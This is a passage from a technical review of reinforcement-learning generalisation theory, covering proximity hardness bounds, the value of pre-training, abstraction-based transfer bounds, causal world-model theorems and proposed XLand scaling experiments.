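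Weak Proximity sounds like enough, since every episode begins in the starting state. But Malik and colleagues prove that it is not. For any k ≥ 3, there is a distribution of deterministic environments that satisfies Weak Proximity with α = 0, identical transitions and reward differences proportional to 1/H. Each environment is also easy to solve separately. From any state, a known algorithm finds an optimal policy with at most a constant multiple of |A|Hᵏ queries, where |A| is the number of actions. Even so, any algorithm needs a total of at least

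Ω( min{ |A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ } ) queries

to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. Here Ω means "at least a constant multiple of", and d is the number of features that describe each state and action. A linear policy chooses actions by a weighted sum of those features.

The result is strong because it holds under assumptions that are unusually favourable to the algorithm. Drawing new environments does not count towards the number of queries, and a query can test any action in any state without first playing through to that state. With two actions, 100 steps and enough features, the bound is still of the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, queries.

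### How the common path stays hidden

The proof uses a binary tree in which each step goes left or right. Halfway down, the tree has split into very many identical-looking subtrees. In every environment, each subtree contains exactly one path that gives the full reward of 1, spread in small amounts along the lower part of the path.

In all but one of the subtrees, the rewarded path changes from one environment to the next. In the remaining subtree, it always leads to the same leaf. The policy that follows this path earns 1 in every environment, so Weak Proximity holds. In any other subtree, a policy that follows a fixed path earns at most 2/H on average over the distribution.

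An agent can solve a single environment by entering any subtree, searching a modest number of states for the first reward and following the rewards to the bottom. The path it finds probably works only in that environment, so it learns almost nothing about the others. To find the common path, it must first locate the right subtree.

However, the construction allows a shortcut. Within one environment, the rewarded path takes the same turns in every subtree except the special one. An algorithm can find the path in one subtree, then check the same position in the others until it finds one with no reward there. This takes on the order of 2^(H/2) checks rather than 2ᴴ, so the construction supports a smaller exponent than the theorem states. The conclusion still holds, since an episode of 100 steps would require on the order of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, checks.

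Malik and colleagues prove similar bounds for environments with identical rewards and slightly different transitions. They also consider agents that can make further queries in the test environment. Such an agent may need exponentially many queries during training to have a probability of at least 1/2 of solving the test environment substantially faster than an untrained agent, even though learning that environment from scratch is still feasible.

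### When the common policy is easy to find

The tree violates Strong Proximity. If the agent starts halfway down, in one of the ordinary subtrees, the best path depends on the environment, so no single policy is near-optimal from there.

Under Strong Proximity, Malik and colleagues prove a positive result for an algorithm that builds a policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples many environments, adds the immediate reward of each action to an estimate of the best return available afterwards, and takes the action with the highest average. In the hidden-path tree, these averages would not distinguish between actions at the top, because every subtree offers a return of 1 in every environment. Strong Proximity prevents an early choice from trapping the agent, because the common policy remains nearly optimal wherever the agent ends up.

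The result assumes that:

- all environments share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions;
- the algorithm can estimate the best possible return from any state of a sampled environment, to within an error β, at reasonable cost.

With high probability, the average return is then within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best possible, where H is the episode length and the designer chooses ε. The rewards may differ by any amount, as long as the common policy exists. But the terms 3αH and 3βH grow with the length of the episode. If α is 0.01 and episodes last 100 steps, 3αH is 3, which makes the guarantee useless for returns between 0 and 1. Malik and colleagues show that the growth with βH is nearly unavoidable.

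They describe the positive result as several steps removed from practice. For instance, cars in different countries encounter different traffic signs, so their environments do not share the same observed states. The result might apply if someone supplied a function that translated each sign into its meaning, but learning such a function can itself take exponentially many queries in the worst case. They suggest that a necessary and sufficient condition lies somewhere between the two kinds of proximity.

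### What pre-training can save

In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how much pre-training helps an agent that can keep learning in the test environment. They drew the training and test environments independently from the same distribution, so the limits they found apply even within the training distribution. They left out-of-distribution tests for future work.

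An agent that cannot learn during the test could aim to match either the best policy for the particular environment it is in or the single policy with the best average performance over the distribution of environments.

Even with unlimited training, an agent may be unable to match the best policy for each environment. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments, each with one state and ten actions. In environment 1 only action 1 gives a reward of 1, in environment 2 only action 2 does, and so on, while all other actions give 0. An agent that must choose once, without knowing which environment it is in, gets an average reward of 0.1, while the best policy for each environment gets 1. The agent falls short by 0.9 even if every test environment appeared in training and the generalisation gap is zero.

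The second standard can be met in small environments. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that, with probability at least 2/3, comes within ε of the best average return. The number of training environments it needs is proportional to 1/ε², as in supervised learning, and to a measure of how many different policies there are. This is consistent with the exponential bound of Malik and colleagues, because the algorithm's requirements grow with the number of states, and the hidden-path tree has about 2ᴴ states.

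If the agent may play K episodes in the test environment, it can find out where it is. Ye and colleagues then measure its regret, the total reward it loses over the K episodes compared with the best policy for that environment. They let one agent know the exact distribution of environments, which is more than any pre-training could teach it, and compare it with an agent that knows nothing about the distribution. For a certain set of environments, they prove that as K grows without limit,

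regret with the distribution known ÷ regret without it ≥ 1/16

In the long run, therefore, no amount of pre-training can reduce the regret by more than a factor of 16. Ye and colleagues suspect the true factor may be close to 1. Pre-training gives the agent a fixed amount of information, while the test environment keeps supplying more.

The proof uses bandit problems, which have a single state and one action per episode. It assumes that every combination of average rewards is possible, so the distribution may be sharply concentrated around a few combinations but cannot exclude any. The proof would not apply if pre-training could rule out all but a few clearly different environments.

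### Larger savings in the short run

Pre-training can help much more when the number of test episodes is fixed. Ye and colleagues' algorithm, Policy Collection-Elimination, uses pre-training to collect a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every environment. In the test environment, it runs the policy with the highest predicted return and discards it if the actual rewards fall short of the prediction.

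Its regret is roughly √(CK), where C is the smallest number of environments that together have a probability of at least 1 − 1/√K. Without pre-training, the usual bound is roughly √(SAHK), for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Suppose that S = 100, A = 5, H = 20 and K = 10,000, and that 25 environments cover almost all of the distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

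- without pre-training: √(100 × 5 × 20 × 10,000) = 10,000
- with pre-training: √(25 × 10,000) = 500

The total reward in each episode is at most 1, so the first bound allows the agent to get no reward at all, while the second limits the loss to 5% of the maximum. However, the pre-training needs on the order of CK sampled environments, which is 250,000 here. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on √(CK) for every distribution.

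*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) shows what further assumptions can achieve. The agent knows every detail of M possible environments but not which one it is in, and the paper considers its worst-case regret rather than its average regret. In general, this regret still grows with √K, as it does for an agent that learns from scratch.

Regret can grow more slowly with K if every pair of environments has a reachable state and action that clearly distinguishes them. An earlier algorithm tests these state-action pairs to identify the environment, then switches to the best policy for it. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of K, but also with M². Mutti and Tamar prove that, under this assumption alone, regret must grow at least in proportion to M, which would be a serious problem with thousands of environments.

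Some sets of environments have structure that avoids this limit. If a single test can always eliminate half of the remaining environments, 1,000 candidates require only about ten tests. Environments may also fall into clusters, as when a film recommender first finds out which genre a user likes and then tests individual films. Or a few actions may be informative in every environment, such as lighting a torch before crossing unknown ground in the dark. How quickly an agent can adapt therefore depends on both how many environments there are and how easily it can tell them apart.

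### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these theorems show that difficult sets of environments exist, not that they are common. Malik and colleagues designed their tree to hide the common path, and nothing suggests that the common path in video game levels is similarly hidden. Keshari's StarPilot agents, for instance, needed only 200 training levels to play new ones well. The uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe is more widespread, because it affects any agent with limited training data to some degree. It does little harm if one policy is close to optimal in every environment consistent with the evidence, but a great deal if the agent repeats a wrong choice or cannot reverse it.

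"Within-distribution" therefore describes where the test environments come from, not how well an agent can perform in them. A researcher who reports a shortfall within the distribution should also state which policy the agent is compared with. An agent may fall short of the best policy for each environment because it lacks information that no training could supply. If it falls short of the policy that performs best on average, more training environments or a better algorithm could in principle help.

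For trained language models, it is now possible to guarantee a useful level of performance within the distribution. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models with billions of parameters that learn from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Earlier bounds for models of this size usually grew with the number of parameters, and so guaranteed nothing. Theirs depends on how far the changes made in training can be compressed. With probability at least 1 − δ, for rewards between 0 and 1,

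average reward on new prompts ≥ average reward on training prompts − (1 + √(1/n)) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the size of the compressed changes in bits. With 10,000 prompts, 100 answers per prompt, δ = 0.05 and changes that fit into 100 bits, the subtracted term is about 0.07. If the changes took a million bits, the term would be about 6.5, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

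To make the changes small enough, Zhu and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a second one to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the accuracy of the model before training, and within 6–11% of the accuracy they achieved.

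The guarantee applies to a particular trained model, so it does not contradict the worst-case theorems, which concern whether an algorithm can find a good policy. It holds only if the new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to tasks with several rounds of interaction, but exclude environments whose behaviour changes between training and deployment, such as live online tools.

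## Conditions under which a policy transfers

To guarantee good performance outside the training distribution, a researcher must assume that the test environments share something with the training environments. Mustakim and Lehnert assume that the rewards, transitions and observations stay the same and only the starting states change. The test episodes may start so far from the training episodes that the two have no states in common.

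### A bound for new starting states

As in the sign-chain task, an agent that treats every history as a separate case cannot handle such a change. A state abstraction can help because it sorts infinitely many histories into a finite number of groups, and the agent can encounter every group during training.

The groups, called abstract states, form a small MDP of their own. Training and test starting states can produce different abstract MDPs. The agent learns the best policy for the abstract training MDP and follows it in the test. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that its loss, compared with the best possible test policy, is at most the sum of an approximation error and an OOD estimation error. The approximation error arises because the abstraction merges situations that differ. The OOD estimation error arises because the abstract training and test MDPs differ. In full, the bound is

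J(π\*) − J(π_φ) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_d [ a_r + (γ/2) V_max a_p + o_r + (γ/2) V_max o_p ]

- J is the expected discounted return from the test starting states.
- π\* is the best policy for those starting states, and π_φ is the best policy for the abstract training MDP under the abstraction φ.
- γ is the discount, and V_max is the maximum possible return, which equals the maximum reward R_max divided by 1 − γ.
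- d is a visitation distribution. It gives the discounted frequency of each history and action in the test. The sum Σ_d has two terms, one with the frequencies under π\* and one with those under π_φ.
- a_r and a_p are the approximation errors in rewards and transitions. They are the average differences, weighted by d, between the real test task and the abstract test MDP.
- o_r and o_p are the OOD estimation errors, which are the corresponding average differences between the abstract training and test MDPs.

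The transition difference for one state and action is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next abstract states, so it lies between 0 and 2. If an action always works in training but fails 1% of the time in the test, the difference is |1 − 0.99| + |0 − 0.01| = 0.02.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, so that V_max = 10. If the only error is o_p = 0.02 under both visitation distributions, the loss is at most

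1/(1 − 0.9) × 2 × (0.9/2) × 10 × 0.02 = 1.8

The agent's return therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most 18% of the maximum possible return. A reward mismatch of 0.02 would reduce the return by at most 0.4. A transition mismatch of the same size can reduce it more, because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards. The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, the same transition mismatch gives a bound of 198, although no policy can lose more than 100.

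Weighting errors by how often the agent encounters them allows much coarser abstractions than older theories did. Suppose an agent starts 100 steps to the right of a goal and must keep walking left, and the abstraction merges all 100 positions into one state. The abstract MDP then predicts that each step left reaches the goal with probability 1/100. The transition difference is 1.98 at the last position but only 0.02 at the other 99, so it averages about 0.04 along the route, ignoring discounting. A theory based on the worst position would rule out this abstraction, even though the agent doesn't need to know its position to keep walking left.

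### Four sources of error

Mustakim and Lehnert list four reasons why an agent may choose poor actions during testing. The examples here involve a delivery robot in an office building.

| Error | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The abstraction merges histories that require different actions | The robot treats all lifts alike, but some skip its floor |
| Type 2 | Training is too short to learn about every abstract state | The robot used the goods lift only once |
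| Type 3 | The test leads to abstract states that training rarely or never visited | The robot now starts behind a locked door, and has never met one |
| Type 4 | The abstract training and test MDPs differ | Lifts near the new starting points break down more often |

Type 1 is the approximation error, and the other three are estimation errors. More training from the same starting states can remove Type 2 errors but not Type 4 errors.

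Adding abstract states reduces Type 1 errors, because the agent can make finer distinctions, but it also leaves more states for training to miss. Mustakim and Lehnert calculate the expected share of test visits that go to abstract states unseen in training. For N abstract states and T training steps, it is

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

With 1,000 training steps, this share is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and about 50% for 1,000 abstract states. The calculation assumes that the training and test visitation frequencies are independent and uniformly random, which is pessimistic if the two tasks are related.

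The published corollary states that the approximation error shrinks like 1/N^|A|, where N is the number of abstract states and |A| is the number of actions. This doesn't match its proof, because the supporting lemma gives N^(−1/|A|) for the reward part. With 16 abstract states and 4 actions, these are 1/65,536 and 1/2. The lemma's bound for the transition part does not approach zero as N grows. A designer therefore cannot use the corollary to choose the number of abstract states, and an experiment provides better evidence for a trade-off.

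### The warm-cold lattice

The experiment is a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid. After each move it sees "warm" if it has come closer to the goal and "cold" if it has moved away. It never sees its position. To act well, it only needs to know which of eight directions the goal lies in, four straight and four diagonal.

The abstraction keeps only a fixed number of the most recent moves and their feedback. Training episodes started within three steps of the goal. For each possible memory, a program went through the positions the agent could be in and counted how often each move was optimal. During the test, the agent chose each move with probability proportional to its count. If there were no counts for its current memory, it moved at random.

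When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, a memory of four steps worked best. Memories of one or two steps led to many more mistakes, and longer memories also did worse than four.

Short memories fail because they lose information the agent needs. If the agent remembers only that its last move was up and the feedback was "warm", it does not know whether the goal is also to the left or to the right. This is a Type 1 error. A longer memory reduces it because an agent that remembers four steps can have feedback from both axes.

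Long memories fail because training did not cover them. An agent that starts 50 steps from the goal may move right ten times in a row and see "warm" each time. A training episode that starts three steps from the goal cannot contain such a run unless the agent first wanders off. The agent's memory is then missing from the table and it moves at random, although a person would know to keep going right. Mustakim and Lehnert found that agents with long memories made few mistakes when their memory was in the table and many when it was not, which identifies the problem as a Type 3 error.

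Each remembered step is one of eight combinations of move and feedback, so there are up to 64 possible memories for two steps, 4,096 for four steps and about a billion for ten. Even the best memory length therefore allows far more abstract states than the eight directions the task requires. A fixed window of recent steps is a crude abstraction, and an abstraction that tracked the direction itself could presumably do better.

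The policy also transferred well across distances. In tests that started as close to the goal as in training, the agent made about two mistakes per episode, which are hard to avoid because it needs at least two moves to orient itself. When it started further away, it made more mistakes in total but no more per unit of distance.

As in the sign-chain task, Mustakim and Lehnert supplied the abstraction themselves, and they leave finding algorithms that learn one to future work. The program that filled the table also knew the agent's true position, so the experiment contains no Type 2 errors and does not show what an agent would learn by trial and error. Calculating the bound for a real task requires the test transitions and the best test policy, which a developer rarely has in advance.

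Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that agents may generalise better with fewer abstract states than with larger models. Their experiments do not test this, because neither used a neural network. A network's size also does not determine how many situations it distinguishes, and a large network could in principle learn a small abstraction.

### What a robust agent must know

A suitable abstraction is sufficient for transfer to new starting states, but it may not be necessary. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) establishes a necessary condition for robustness. It proves that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

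A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a list of correlations, it therefore predicts what happens when someone intervenes, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, possibly after seeing some of the variables, and receives a utility. It requires low regret under every "local intervention", which changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables. Such a rule may fix the value, add a constant to it or swap yes for no. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these interventions and cope with losing some of its observations. The other main assumptions are:

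- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Image classification satisfies this condition, but most reinforcement learning does not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise an agent could always act well without knowing anything about them.
- The agent receives a description of each shift.
- Whoever extracts the model from the agent's behaviour knows the utility function and the list of variables, which includes all common causes.

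If the agent is optimal under all these shifts, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. The proof excludes rare, finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

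### Reading a causal model from decisions

For example, a factory machine may be oiled or dry, and it may run or jam. Each morning an agent decides whether to send a mechanic, without seeing the machine. It gets a reward of 1 if it sends a mechanic when the machine is jammed or sends nobody when the machine is running, and 0 otherwise. An oiled machine runs with probability 0.8 and a dry one with probability 0.3, but an observer who studies the agent does not know these probabilities.

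The observer tells the agent about a mixture of two interventions. With probability q, someone oils the machine and leaves it alone. Otherwise, someone deliberately jams it. An oiled machine runs with probability 0.8, so under the mixture the machine runs with probability 0.8q, and the agent should send nobody if q is above 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The observer asks for decisions at many values of q and finds that the agent switches at 0.625. The machine must be equally likely to run or jam at that point, so the observer can infer that an oiled machine runs with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

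A similar set of questions about a dry machine gives a probability of 0.3. Since the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude from the agent's decisions alone that oiling affects whether the machine runs.

An imperfect agent's switching point gives only a range for the probability. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.1, it can switch at any point where the two decisions differ in expected utility by no more than 0.1, so a switch at 0.625 is consistent with any probability from 0.72 to 0.88. Richens and Everitt ran their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how its errors depended on the agent's regret.

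The example also shows why ordinary training data may not be enough. If 60% of machines are oiled, then 60% run, and oiled machines run more often than dry ones. The same figures would arise if workers were instead more likely to oil machines that already run. Suppose the factory then runs out of oil. If oil keeps machines running, only 30% will run and the agent should send the mechanic. If it does not, 60% will still run and the agent should send nobody.

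As with the blue light, the training data fit both possibilities. Richens and Everitt conclude that some transfer problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem. Training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but may not provide the data it needs to do so.

### Objections to the causal theorem

Real agents must usually work out for themselves that their environment has changed. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theorem assumes the agent is told about the shift through a channel outside that environment. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unannounced shift is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could also cope with an announced shift by ignoring the announcement, so it must have the same knowledge as an agent that needs to be told.

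The reply is logically sound, but it covers only agents that achieve low regret. If nobody tells the factory agent whether the machine has been oiled, it cannot do well in both cases, because they call for opposite decisions. Its best compromise is to send the mechanic 40% of the time, with a regret of 0.24 either way. The theorem can therefore apply to an unannounced shift only if the shift leaves some trace in the agent's observations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that uses such traces by keeping a joint belief about its state and the shift that has occurred, but its designer starts with a causal model.

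The post also calls the term "world model" misleading. The theorem shows that a causal model can be reconstructed from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains a separate model that it uses to make decisions. A vast table listing the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. This objection limits what the theorem implies about an agent's internal workings, but not the claim about information, since the table would still contain everything in the causal model.

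The restriction to decisions that leave the environment unchanged is more serious for reinforcement learning, where actions normally change the state. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. They use optimal policies to extract the model.

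Another difficulty is that few real agents have low regret under every local intervention on every variable, including interventions that would never occur in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned part of the causal model, but it is hard to say which part without a theorem about smaller sets of shifts.

### New goals in the same environment

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that can see the full state of a finite environment, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P to within

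√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two bets. For instance, the agent must pull a lever 50 times, and must first bet that a door will open either at most k times or more than k times. If it switches bets when k is around 30, the door probably opens on about 60% of pulls.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.011 when n = 5,001. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But under this bound, the agent's estimates for rare events can still be far off in relative terms. For P = 0.001 and n = 51, the possible error is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. Agents that care only about the next state need no model, since even their optimal decisions put no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

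Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version that needs only low average regret and allows random policies. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's probability of success falls short of the best possible. If one bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent with a regret of 0.03 can choose the worse bet at most 4% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it can choose the worse bet up to about three quarters of the time. Low regret therefore guarantees only that an agent has learned the distinctions that make a clear difference to the goals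 in its test.

When the agent cannot see the full state, low regret no longer determines the underlying transition probabilities without further assumptions, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must still distinguish histories with clearly different predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 result to such settings.

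Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two variables change in the same step, and one causes the other. An agent that knows the probability of each joint outcome of each action can plan for any goal without knowing which variable is the cause. But it needs to know which is the cause to adapt when an intervention changes one of them, such as when a factory runs out of oil.

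### Sufficient and necessary knowledge

The abstraction bound gives a sufficient condition for transfer, as Strong Proximity does for efficient learning. If the four error terms are small, the loss is small, but an agent may also do well when the bound is large. The causal theorem gives a necessary condition. An agent needs the information in a causal model to have low regret under every local intervention, but an agent that faces fewer shifts may need much less.

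The warm-cold agent can succeed with very little information because only its starting position changes. It does not represent its location, its distance from the goal or the reason the feedback changes. If the feedback were reversed, so that "warm" meant moving away, its table would lead it away from the goal. An agent that also had to handle that shift would need information about how the feedback depends on distance. The abstraction can therefore discard most of the environment without contradicting Richens and Everitt's result, which concerns agents that must handle changes to any variable that matters.

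Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model and a description of the shift are enough to work out a policy with low regret. A causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for their class of problems, but the proof does not show how to learn one.

The two conditions help developers prepare for different changes. A developer who expects only longer routes or larger mazes can look for an abstraction that stays valid at every scale, and need not model the rest of the environment. One who expects interventions should check whether the training data are enough to answer the causal questions that decisions will depend on. In the factory, oiling some machines at random and leaving others dry would show whether the oil makes a difference.

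## The argument for studying within-distribution scaling first

Theorems about transfer rest on assumptions that developers can rarely check for a large neural network. Another approach is to train many agents with different amounts of compute and look for a pattern in how well they generalise. Meulemans and colleagues proposed such experiments in 2021 and suggested in a footnote that researchers might have to start with test environments from the training distribution. They were responding to XLand, a simulated 3D world in which the AI company DeepMind had trained agents to play many different games.

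### XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define XLand in these terms:

- A world is the starting state of a 3D space. It fixes the floors and ramps, the positions of objects and players, and the gadget each player carries.
- A goal is a condition on the state, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow cube". It combines simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding) with "and", "or" and "not".
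- A game is a set of goals, one for each player.
- A task consists of a world, a game and the policies of the other players.

In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. A player receives a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is met. Episodes last 900 steps, so the return is at most 900. The agent sees the world in the first person and knows its own goal, but it does not observe the other players' goals or its own reward.

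A square world nine tiles wide has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and about 200 basic relations yield more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The controls and physics are the same in all of them.

At any point in training, most tasks teach an agent little, because it either earns no reward or already does well. In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered the training tasks. The agent and a random policy each played a proposed task ten times, and the task entered training only if the agent usually beat the random policy but had not yet mastered the task. Each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

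The main test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven sets of co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. None of its worlds or games had occurred in training, not even with the objects' colours exchanged. The agent's score in each game was its return divided by the best return that any mixture of earlier agents could achieve. The final agent scored at least 82% in nine games out of ten, with a median of 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because the benchmark is the play of earlier agents, not perfect play. The agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The rest were impossible even for a person, for instance because they required an opponent to pick something up.

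The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which their generator could produce only rarely or never. The agent's average return on these was 585 out of 900, but its success depended on what was new in the task. It played hide and seek well. It had never trained on that game, but it had trained on games in which it had to see an opponent with some other goal, so the test mostly recombined familiar parts. In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, which the training generator could not produce. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed it. DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often appears accidental, although it occurs consistently.

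In the "gap tasks", a chasm separated the agent from an object it had to be near. The agent needed to build a ramp across, because nothing that fell in could get out. No training world had such a trap, and the agents fell in and earned no reward.

### Compute and complexity

Observers compared XLand with language models, whose performance improves predictably with compute, data and model size. Meulemans and colleagues objected that developers train a language model on the same languages its users write in, whereas XLand is far from any real environment. They imagine that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had learned only from sentences in basic English that begin with the subject. It would be unclear how far anyone could extrapolate from its scaling curves to a model of unrestricted text. Similarly, forecasters extrapolating from XLand need to know how the compute required for good generalisation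 grows with problem complexity.

A commenter under the post was fairly confident that the restricted GPT-3 would scale in the usual way. The commenter argued that scaling curves for different kinds of data and networks tend to differ in their constants, not their exponents. But the commenter was talking about text-prediction error, and agreed that nobody knew how a lack of variety would affect performance on later tasks.

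Meulemans and colleagues would measure within-distribution generalisation by sampling many test tasks from the training distribution and normalising the agent's score on each, ideally so that random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1. The agent generalises sufficiently if its normalised score is above a threshold on almost all of the tasks.

An average score would hide failures. Suppose one agent scores 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the others, while a second agent scores 0.8 on every task. Both average 0.8, but only the second meets a requirement of at least 0.7 on 95% of tasks. The requirement also has to cover almost all tasks, rather than all, because about 5% of XLand's test tasks were impossible.

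Meulemans and colleagues propose fixing this standard and plotting the compute needed to reach it against complexity. They advise trying several reasonable standards, because the form of the scaling law could depend on which one is used.

Sampling test tasks from the training distribution is hard in XLand because the filter kept adapting that distribution to each agent. If every agent took its test tasks from its own latest training distribution, better agents would face harder tests. DeepMind's fixed test set avoids this, but it contains easy and hard tasks in different proportions from training. Dropping the filter makes agents perform worse. When Stooke and colleagues did so, the score that agents reached in nine games out of ten fell by about 65%.

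Complexity has four dimensions in the proposal, which researchers could vary separately:

| Dimension | In XLand | In a simple 2D environment |
|---|---|---|
| State space | area, number of floor levels, objects | area, objects |
| Game space | types of relation, number combined in a goal | types of relation |
| Action space | extra actions, such as throwing | extra actions, such as picking up objects |
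| Other players | number of players | number of players |

Movement is harder to vary than the other actions, because removing ways to move might leave an agent unable to explore, and adding a jump might make some tasks trivial.

### Counting policies

To give a rough idea of why complexity might matter, Meulemans and colleagues count the possible policies in a simple case. A deterministic policy without memory must name one action for each combination of state and game. With |S| states and |G| games there are |S| × |G| combinations, and each can have any of |A| actions, so

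number of policies = |A|^(|S| × |G|)

With four actions, ten states and three games, there are 30 combinations of state and game, and so 4³⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁸. A fourth game raises the number to 4⁴⁰, about a million times as many. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and games, but only as a power of the number of actions. The number of states can itself grow exponentially with the number of objects. If each of n objects can be in any of ten places, there are 10ⁿ states, and the exponent in the number of policies grows in proportion.

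The count greatly overstates how hard learning usually is, because an agent does not try policies one at a time. If it finds out immediately whether each action was right, it can learn the right action for each of the 30 combinations separately in at most four attempts, which makes at most 120 attempts in total rather than 10¹⁸. A neural network may need fewer, since what it learns in one state can apply to similar states and games.

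XLand's agents had memory, which makes the number of policies much larger because a policy can respond differently to every history. With ten possible observations, there are 1,000 different sequences of three. In some families of environments the search really is exponential, as in the hidden-path tree that satisfies Weak Proximity. Counting policies doesn't distinguish that tree from an easy family of the same size, so the count is a poor guide to the shape of a scaling law, which only experiments could reveal.

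### Two proposed experiments

Meulemans and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in XLand and a cheaper one that more people could run. In the XLand version, researchers would train agents with one algorithm while varying the complexity, model size, compute and number of training samples. They would first look for a separate law for each dimension of complexity, then test whether the laws depend on one another. They would also measure the compute used to run the simulator separately from the compute used to train the network, since a larger world slows the simulator even if the agent learns just as quickly.

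The experiments would be very expensive. An XLand agent processed about 50,000 steps per second on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 200 billion steps would take 46 days. Testing every combination of five settings for each of three dimensions would require 125 such runs, without varying the size of the model. Meulemans and colleagues doubted that even DeepMind could afford many variations, and DeepMind had not released XLand to anyone else.

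The cheaper version uses a flat world in which agents move as points, with goals such as "agent one is close to the yellow square". It would use small networks and leave out most of DeepMind's additional training methods. Its results might not extend to larger environments, but they could show whether a regular relationship exists, and therefore whether the XLand version would be worth the money. A later comment on the post announced XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-based reimplementation that can run a trillion steps in under 40 hours on eight A100 GPUs. That is five times as many steps as an XLand agent took, though each step is far simpler.

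Another commenter opposed the project because scaling laws would also tell AI developers how much to invest in scaling. The authors replied that large developers would probably take little notice of the small version, and that better forecasts would help safety researchers choose what to work on. They agreed that some caution in publishing results might make sense. They also thought complexity was overwhelmingly likely to matter a lot, in which case the results would temper the expectations that XLand had raised.

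### A conditional recommendation

The proposal includes tests outside the training distribution. Agents could train with some colours, objects or games and be tested on others. Meulemans and colleagues would focus on test tasks that are close to the training tasks or relevant to some application.

The argument for waiting appears only in a footnote, which says that sufficient generalisation might be unattainable even in simpler environments, depending on how one interprets "out-of-distribution". If so, the footnote suggests, researchers who study scaling should probably keep to test environments from the training distribution "until more progress has been made on OOD generalization". It does not assert that sufficient generalisation is in fact unattainable.

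The footnote does not explain why the advice follows from the condition, but the rest of the post suggests a reason. A scaling law relates compute to some measure of success, which must mean the same thing at every point on the curve. Success on tasks sampled from the training distribution is such a measure. Outside that distribution, "new objects" in one experiment may be much harder than "new objects" in another, and without an agreed measure of distance between tasks, researchers cannot plot the two results on the same axis.

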